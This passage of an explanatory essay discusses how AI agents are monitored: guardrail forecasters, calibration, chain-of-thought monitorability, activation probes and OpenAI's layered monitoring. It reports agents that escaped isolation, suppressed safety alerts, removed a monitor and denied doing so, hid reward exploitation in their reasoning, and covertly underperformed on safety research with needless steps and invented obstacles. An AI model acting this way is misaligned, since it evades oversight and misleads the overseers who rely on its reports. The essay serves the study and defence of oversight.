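*DreamGuard* uses a much smaller world model that keeps a fixed-size numerical summary of the trajectory. The model predicts how the proposed action would change this summary, rather than making predictions in words. DreamGuard then calculates two scores from the predicted summary, one for an immediate hazard and another for a trajectory heading towards one. It combines the scores, giving weight to warning signs that persist over several steps, and interrupts the agent if the result is too high.

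The monitor was trained on SafetyDrift, a collection of trajectories in which risk builds up gradually. On new trajectories from it, the monitor caught 96.3% of the unsafe ones and raised false alarms on 3.7% of the safe ones. It usually intervened before the first hazardous action, by 3.6 steps on average. The test set was probably small, since every detection and false-alarm rate reported for it is a multiple of 1/27.

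The designers then used the same thresholds on three other collections, where most hazards are immediate.

| Test collection | Unsafe trajectories caught | False alarms on safe trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift (source of the training data) | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

DreamGuard's thresholds were set to limit false alarms on safe trajectories from SafetyDrift, and its false-alarm rate on AgentDojo was eight times as high. A company would have to set the thresholds again using records of its own agents' work. Early warning also became rarer on ASSE-Security, where DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 34.8% of unsafe trajectories.

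Memory helped most by reducing false positives. Without the running summary, the system caught every unsafe trajectory in ASSE-Security but also flagged 73.7% of the safe ones. An action that looks alarming by itself is often harmless given the earlier actions, so giving a monitor more of the record can reduce false positives as well as improve detection.

The DreamGuard paper also tested SafePred on SafetyDrift. SafePred flagged 37.0% of the unsafe trajectories and 44.4% of the safe ones, so a flag was weak evidence that a trajectory was safe. Part of this poor result may come from moving SafePred to a new setting, since it depends on the safety rules it receives. SafePred also took 7.7 seconds per check, compared with 0.03 for DreamGuard. In a live test with an agent running on GPT-5.1, DreamGuard had the best combination of safety and usefulness among the guardrails tested. It preserved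 90.4% of the agent's usefulness, but its safety rate was only 72.9%.

### Forecasts in use

These studies measured how safe the agents were at the end, but not whether the forecasts were right or caused the improvement. Zhao and colleagues examined each stage separately, using two environments. HarnessAudit consists of office jobs with rules about permissions and private information, and IS-Bench consists of simulated household tasks.

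They compared agents with no forecasts, agents that could ask for a forecast but were free to ignore it, and agents whose actions a forecast could block. The table gives their HarnessAudit scores out of 100.

| Agent's model | Safety: none | Safety: optional | Safety: binding | Completion: none | Completion: optional | Completion: binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
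| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Binding forecasts made all four agents safer on the office jobs, but three of them completed less work. The models also had to process more than six times as much text. On the household tasks, binding forecasts raised the share of runs that ended in confirmed safe success from 20% to 33% for Gemini 3.7 Flash but lowered it for the other three agents. Using a different model as the predictor for the Qwen agent gave much the same pattern on the office jobs, so the trade-off did not come only from a model checking its own proposals.

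Forecasts helped little when agents could choose whether to consult them. Agents consulted the predictor in 25% to 47% of the office jobs and usually changed their proposals afterwards, but at most 20% of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one. Some agents took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation of their existing plans. One filed a compliance report on that basis, and the evaluators found that it had broken an access rule. An agent with a hidden goal would have even less reason to follow optional advice.

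### How far ahead the forecasts reach

Zhao and colleagues tested the forecasts themselves by stopping recorded trajectories at a proposed action and asking a model whether the record of that action, or of a particular later one, would be risky. The forecasts reached up to five actions past the proposed one on HarnessAudit and up to two on IS-Bench. The study used seven prediction models, five in each environment.

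Each forecast covers only one action. Suppose an agent reads an internal report, drafts a summary, publishes it with private names and then confirms that it is done. Only the third action counts as risky, so the correct forecast for the fourth is "safe" even though the harm has already happened. A guardrail needs the probability that harm will occur at any point, which this test does not measure.

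Many models had high accuracy but missed many risky actions. If 5% of actions are risky, a model that never gives a warning is right 95% of the time. Recall, the share of risky actions that a model identifies, is more informative. For several models, recall fell sharply for actions after the proposed one, even where accuracy stayed about the same. But recall stayed relatively stable for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict how agents' environments change, when it judged each future action directly. Some results on the household tasks also improved again at the longest forecast range.

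The study also varied the "policy information" given to the predictor, meaning the safety rules for the task, not the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. In one condition, the predictor received the full rules, and in another, it received rules drawn from a set of training examples. The household tasks also had a condition in which it received only general safety advice.

Giving models the full rules could improve recall and help them identify which rule an action would break, although it did not always produce the highest accuracy. On the household tasks, high accuracy with weak recall was especially common when models lacked the full rules. Without the rule that a report must leave out private names, for example, a predictor can hardly warn that the agent is about to break it.

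This information helps define the harm in the harm formula but gives no evidence about the agent's goal, so the study does not test whether considering the goal improves predictions. An experiment could test this by giving the same predictor the agent's true goal, a false goal or no goal, and comparing its forecasts. The benefit of knowing the true goal should be small for the proposed action, which the predictor can already see, and larger for later actions, which the agent has yet to choose. In the storage account, a predictor could learn from the rules that losing the only copy of a file is harmful, but it would need a belief about the agent's goal to predict whether the agent will use its deletion rights to cause that loss.

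### When the forecast is wrong

Zhao and colleagues then deliberately degraded the forecasts. In one condition, they kept the predictor's judgement of whether an action was risky but replaced its explanation with irrelevant text. The Qwen agent's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, and its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The system could still block risky actions, but the agent no longer had the information it needed to correct them. The same replacement lowered both scores for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

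When the researchers reversed the forecasts, so that the guardrail blocked what the predictor rated safe and allowed what it rated risky, the Qwen agent's safety score rose to 90.1 and its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini's safety score was 100, with a completion score of 4.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so a high safety score doesn't prove that a guardrail's predictions are accurate.

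Better evidence about the next step helped only sometimes. When the researchers ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the real result, Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, but Qwen's and GLM's scores stayed about the same as with ordinary forecasts. Agents still broke rules later in the job, because checking one action does little to predict what the agent will do with its result.

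In one household task, a guardrail correctly warned of a hazard but failed to prevent the unsafe action. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulator did not allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor's output included the fact that the strip was still live, but its risk estimate had fallen to 0.45, below the limit of 0.7. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

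### From labels to probabilities over goals

Under the theory, a monitor should assign each goal a calibrated probability. Of all the records where it gives the destructive goal a probability of 20%, about a fifth should come from agents that have that goal. The tests described here measure a different skill, recognising a harmful record or action, and none of them scores probabilities over goals.

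A monitor could label every record correctly without being able to tell the agents' goals apart. An agent that means to destroy the backups but has so far only tidied has a safe record, while a careless agent and a malicious one that delete the same archive both have unsafe records. A monitor could also be highly accurate and still be useless for the guardrail's decision. After the three steps in the storage account, five agents in six are honest. If a monitor called all of them safe, every destructive agent would get deletion rights, yet the monitor would be right 83% of the time, which happens to match StepGuard's average on trajectories.

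These systems' scores are not probabilities of harm either. SafePred's score measures severity. DreamGuard was trained on labels that are 1 for the hazardous action and smaller for earlier steps, shrinking with distance from the hazard, so a step well before certain disaster has a low label. The system then combines three scores with a formula suited to independent warnings, although two of them are averages of the same numbers. A score of 0.3 therefore does not mean that harm follows in 30% of cases, though DreamGuard's thresholds can still limit false alarms.

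TACIT produces a number between 0 and 1 that is called a probability, but its training gave safe and unsafe records equal weight. Even if the number were calibrated for that balanced mixture, it would need correcting for real use. Evidence that gives a 90% probability that a record is unsafe when half of all records are unsafe gives only about 0.9% when one record in 1,000 is.

Some monitors come closer to what the theory requires. According to *DreamGuard*, two other systems, ProbGuard and one also called SafetyDrift, estimate the probability of a future violation from hand-defined safety states. Such a state describes how dangerous the situation has become, for example whether the agent has read private data and can send messages outside the company. It does not describe the agent's goal, so an honest agent and a destructive one in the same state would get the same estimate.

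Testing how accurately a monitor assigns probabilities to goals would require agents whose goals the researchers know, like the simulated pedestrians and hackers in goal recognition research. Honest, careless and destructive agents would do the same jobs, and the monitor would give a probability for each goal after every step. The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the agent has the goal, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. If one agent in six is destructive, a monitor that always gives a 16.7% probability that the agent is destructive scores 0.139, compared with 0.167 for one that always gives 0% and 0.833 for one that always gives 100%.

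Checking small probabilities would take many runs. If a monitor gives 100 agents a 1% chance of being destructive and two of them are, the true rate could easily be 1% or 2%. With 1,000 agents, those rates would produce about 10 and 20 destructive agents, a difference large enough to detect most of the time. Testing a guardrail with a limit near 1% would take at least 1,000 runs for each kind of job, because a monitor calibrated on one kind may be wrong about another.

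## Evidence beyond the actions and the question of motive

Some goals lead to the same actions until it is too late to intervene, so a monitor that sees only the actions cannot tell the goals apart. But most agents also write out their reasoning, and the developer of an agent's underlying model can record the model's internal activations and rerun the agent under changed conditions.

For each kind of evidence, the monitor adds the logarithm of another likelihood ratio to the log-odds of a goal. The ratio depends on the history because the agent's reasoning and activations are partly about actions the monitor has already counted. If an agent writes that it will shorten the retention period and then does so, the sentence gives almost no evidence beyond the action itself.

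### Written reasoning

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before it acts. In the storage account, an agent might write that nobody can restore an expired backup, so the company won't be able to undo the deletion. Suppose that destructive agents write something like this in 20% of jobs and honest ones in 0.1%. After the three suspicious steps, such a passage would raise the probability of the destructive goal from 16.7% to about 98%. Its absence would lower the probability only to about 14%, because most destructive agents in this example don't write such a passage either.

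Training can make silence even less informative. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, meaning a way to earn a good grade without doing the task as intended, the model may take fewer shortcuts or only stop mentioning them. Suppose it never mentions a shortcut it didn't take, and leaves 10% of the shortcuts it takes unmentioned before the penalty and 40% afterwards. Silence then lowers the log-odds that it took a shortcut by 2.3 nats before the penalty, but by only 0.9 afterwards. A monitor that kept using the old figure would underestimate the chance that a silent model had taken a shortcut.

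OpenAI has seen this problem in its own agents, some of which kept exploiting their rewards while hiding this in their reasoning. The company therefore keeps training samples that a monitor flags and leaves their rewards unchanged, NDTV Profit reports. This removes one incentive to hide misconduct, but training may still reinforce misconduct that earned a high reward.

More capable models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing any reasoning, solve mathematics problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. According to Transformer, that was about ten times better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also the only model tested that could answer a question while writing about something else, and it seemed more likely to manipulate its reasoning when it suspected that someone was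 watching. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which acknowledges a substantial decrease in how well a monitor can use Astra's chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces OpenAI's warning that similar declines in future models would probably leave the company much less confident of detecting many kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as one alternative.

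### Internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that calculates a score from a model's activations. The previous section described probes on a guard's own activations. A probe on the monitored agent could indicate whether the agent believes what it writes, which the text alone does not show.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built probes for this purpose. They avoided the question of intent by training the probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. Most of the 163,016 conversations in their training data contain the evidence needed to label them. For example, an assistant gives a wrong answer on purpose, a user asks whether the answer was accurate, and the assistant replies "Yes". The researchers could then test whether the probes also worked when nothing in the conversation revealed the lie.

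To monitor an agent, the researchers added a question to the record after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answer themselves, once as "No" and once as "Yes", and used the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers. This cancels out any tendency of the probe to score a particular setting high or low regardless of the answer.

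The tests used 700 runs from SHADE-Arena and 3,140 from BashArena, two collections of computer tasks. In some runs the agent had only an ordinary job, and in others it also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. Every step from the first one that served the side task onward counted as positive, and all other steps counted as negative. The best probes ranked a positive step above a negative one 98.7% of the time on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena. The best monitors that read only the text of the actions scored 97.7% and 97.6%.

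Those differences are small, but they were larger at the low false-alarm rates a guardrail needs. With thresholds that flagged 1% of negative steps, one type of probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more positive steps than a monitor built on the model Kimi K3. The researchers chose the thresholds using the test data, so a company choosing them in advance might do worse. The text monitors also could not read the agents' reasoning, and some leading commercial models refused so many requests that the comparison provides little information about them.

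The agents in these tests had explicit instructions to pursue the side task. A goal that a model acquired in training might leave different traces, so Hollinsworth and colleagues also used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Each model denied having various goals, including its own, and the probe had to tell the false denials from the true ones. The researchers removed the models' reasoning, so a false denial could read just like a true one. On five of the eight models, the probes ranked a false denial above a true one between 90.4% and 99.7% of the time. The figures were 81% and 83% for two models trained to have a gender, and 63% for one trained to underperform at mathematics. A much simpler method, comparing how readily the model itself would admit or deny the goal, did about as well on average.

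The most revealing of the eight models recommended a fictional company, Bird Labs, to users who wanted to rent computer chips, but only if its instructions described the user as a business customer. In that setting, the probe caught 94% of the false denials of this goal and wrongly flagged 2% of the true denials. When the instructions described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal then.

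Suppose the company in the storage account example asks the agent, after the three suspicious steps, whether it has any purpose other than tidying, and the agent answers no. At the rates for business customers, a flag from the probe would raise the probability of the destructive goal from 16.7% to about 90%, and no flag would lower it to about 1.2%. At the rates for free customers, neither result would change it. A guardrail that used the business rates when the free-customer rates applied would grant the deletion rights based on an uninformative result. If the agent plans to tidy until step 40 and then destroy the backups, the probe could be uninformative in this way for the first 39 steps.

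Probes of an agent's beliefs can also help to distinguish carelessness from lying. An agent that deletes a live archive and calls it unused has made a mistake if it believes the claim, but has lied if it knows the archive is in use. However, an agent can mislead without saying anything false, and detecting a lie does not show whether the agent is hiding a plan or only a mistake.

Companies that rent an agent over the internet usually cannot record its activations, so in practice this evidence is mostly available to developers.

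### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes a system that combines both kinds of evidence. It has four layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by human responders. The early layers use little computing power and cover a great deal of activity, while the later ones use more computing power on fewer cases.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, with thresholds set low to catch as much as possible, even though this causes false alarms. OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, so it also passes on a random 5% of the activity they do not flag. If the probes missed all 20 parts of a hostile run, and each part were sampled independently, the chance that at least one would reach the next layer would be about 64%. Internal work with Codex, OpenAI's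 coding agent, goes straight to the next layer, as do reinforcement learning runs for the most advanced models.

In Layer 1, a language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, looking for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. For work that skips the probes, the model runs this check at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to free space in its context window. OpenAI intends to shorten the interval between checks to at most 30 minutes.

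If this reviewer flags something, an investigating agent in Layer 2 reconstructs what happened. It can read the monitored agent's records across context windows, check what an evaluation was for, and run code in isolation to examine the evidence, so it can recover an early step that the monitored agent's summary left out. The reviewer and the investigator both rely on the monitored agent's text, so misleading reasoning could fool both. For sensitive work, Layer 3 adds evidence the monitored agent did not write by comparing the conversation with network logs and other system records.

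The system usually brings high-priority security alerts to human responders within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts automatically pause the work. OpenAI tested the system on the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. It alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI believes this would have given its staff enough time to intervene.

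The original incident began in cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors, as Diario TI notes. The models were also running with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The replay is therefore good evidence that monitoring those evaluations would have helped. It is weaker evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI strengthened the system after learning what went wrong, and recorded agents cannot change their behaviour in response to a monitor.

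### Two agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 3 and 6 October, two of OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring while doing ordinary engineering work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

In the first case, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to create evaluation tasks from feedback in the company's Slack channels, and not to post any messages there. The agent at first decided that this rule did not cover automatic safety alerts, and a subagent warned against silencing them. The main agent then changed its mind, had the alerts suppressed, and told the researcher only that no messages had gone out. In the second case, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor while migrating code, although another agent had told it never to do so. When the user asked directly, the agent that had removed the monitor denied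 it.

OpenAI rated neither case at its highest severity level, and nothing stopped either run automatically. The company has seen several other agents launch new work with monitoring switched off, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

OpenAI does not know why the agents did this. They may not have understood what the monitoring was for and may have treated it as another component that got in the way of the job. Or they may have a tendency to avoid monitoring and take any excuse to do so. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that the company is assessing whether its models have this tendency more widely.

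The records leave both explanations open, even though they include reasoning about whether the monitor should stay on. An agent that reads an instruction correctly and then reverses itself may be looking for an excuse, but people also change their minds about ambiguous instructions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the first case as a matter of interpretation. The false denial in the second case looks worse, but an agent with no objection to monitoring might give the same answer to make its work look finished, or because it had lost track of what the migration changed.

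### Experiments that separate motives

To find out which of the two explanations is right, OpenAI plans to build paired evaluations, resample the agents' actions from the same point, and probe their activations. It has not published the designs, but the explanations predict different results.

A paired evaluation gives an agent two jobs that differ in one respect. For example, one job could include a monitor and the other an ordinary usage log that is just as inconvenient. Other pairs could vary what the agent knows or what it stands to gain.

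| Change to the job | If the agent misunderstood | If it tends to avoid monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| An equally inconvenient usage log replaces the monitor | Removes the log about as often | Removes the log less often |
| The instructions explain what the monitor is for | Removes the monitor much less often | Removes it nearly as often, or finds another excuse |
| The monitor no longer gets in the way | Leaves it alone | Still removes it sometimes |

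Suppose agents remove the usage log in 10% of runs. If they misunderstood the monitor, they should remove the monitor at about the same rate, whereas a tendency to avoid monitoring might raise the rate to 30%. Removing the monitor in 14 of 50 runs would be more than 500 times as probable under the second explanation. The runs can count as separate evidence about the model because each starts afresh.

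In resampling, developers copy the record of the incident up to the moment before the agent changed its mind and have the model continue from there many times. A hundred runs show how often the model switches off its monitoring in that situation, not just that it can. This provides the repetition needed to infer intention from behaviour, without risking a real system. Developers can then edit the record. If the agent stops suppressing alerts once the instruction about Slack messages is removed, the instruction was probably the cause. If it continues at the same rate, the instruction was probably a pretext. Developers would have to try several starting points, because an agent that has already written down a justification will tend to follow it.

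OpenAI already uses a similar method to compare models. Different models continue real conversations with identifying details removed, while another language model simulates the tools' responses. Flaws in the simulation can reveal to a model that it is in a test, and a model that tends to avoid monitoring might then behave well. Tests can also make behavior look worse than it is. OpenAI found that models that often reason about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing them.

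Investigators could use a probe to examine the second agent's activations during its denial. If these resembled the activations of a model telling a known lie, confusion would become a less likely explanation. The probe would not show why the agent had removed the monitor, so this evidence is most useful together with the other two kinds.

OpenAI ran a paired evaluation in which its model Astra clearly did worse on coding tasks described as safety research, but the evaluation did not reveal the motive. Researchers had noticed Astra adding unnecessary steps to safety research tasks, abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work on making AI more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were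 described as capabilities work, according to OpenAI's report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In most of the original sessions, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly, and the misalignment monitors did not flag the behaviour.

The experiment shows that the description made the difference, which rules out a general lack of skill. The result could mean that Astra aimed to hold back safety research, or that it was reluctant to do work that seemed questionable but did not openly refuse. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, prefers the second explanation and says there is no evidence that Astra was acting strategically. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits a cautious model well but does not rule out a strategic one. Distinguishing the two would take another pair of tasks,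 perhaps involving safety research that a cautious model would have no reason to object to.

### Recklessness without concealment

An agent can also do damage through recklessness. Suppose an agent in a cybersecurity test is told it is in a simulation, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet. It ignores signs that its target is real and breaks into a real company's system. Unlike the agent in OpenAI's second case, it does not try to conceal what it did.

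In general, the absence of concealment is evidence against a hostile goal. If hostile agents hid their actions 80% of the time and reckless ones 10% of the time, finding no concealment would divide the odds that an agent is hostile rather than reckless by 4.5. This evidence is weaker here, because an agent that believes it is in a simulation, and whose assignment is to break into systems, has little to hide whatever its goals.

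A better test would change what the models believed by giving them unmistakable proof that a target was real. If they stopped immediately, their main fault would be misjudging their surroundings. If they continued, it would be giving too little weight to the damage. Neither result would require a hidden goal to explain it, and either fault would have harmed the same outside systems.

### When a guardrail needs to know the motive

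A guardrail can block some actions regardless of motive. Switching off a monitor is one such action, because oversight is lost whether the agent misunderstood or meant to escape it, and honest agents rarely need to do it. OpenAI's response to its two cases does not depend on why the agents acted as they did. OpenAI requires an automatic reviewer for all internal Codex use and has updated it to block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. The company also plans to terminate any category of work that lacks an adequate case for how it is monitored.

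Motive matters more when the harm depends on what the agent does next. In the storage account, with the careless goal on the list, the probability of harm after three steps was about 17%. The careless goal, with a probability of 69%, accounted for four fifths of that, and the destructive goal, with a probability of 5%, for nearly all the rest. If the guardrail blocks the action and returns a message that the archive is in use, the careless agent's probability of causing harm might fall to 1%, because it never wanted to lose the data, while the destructive agent might look for another route and succeed with a probability of 30%. The total probability of harm would then be about 2%, with the destructive goal accounting for about 70% of it.

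If the agent were known to be careless, a guardrail could therefore explain the problem and let the agent continue, whereas stopping the job would be safer with a destructive agent.

The motive also affects how far the problem extends. If an ambiguous instruction caused the first agent to silence the alerts, rewriting the instruction may be enough. But if the model tends to avoid monitoring, every copy may share that tendency, and developers would have to raise the prior for all of its other jobs and recheck records they had already cleared.

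Paired evaluations and resampling take far longer than a guardrail has to decide on a command. OpenAI's monitoring system accordingly divides the work between investigating agents. One looks for security incidents that may need immediate intervention, and another looks for behaviour that deserves further research even if it poses no immediate danger. The guardrail has to act on the security incidents while the motive is still uncertain. Researchers can use what they learn from the other behaviour to improve the guardrail's priors and likelihoods for later jobs.
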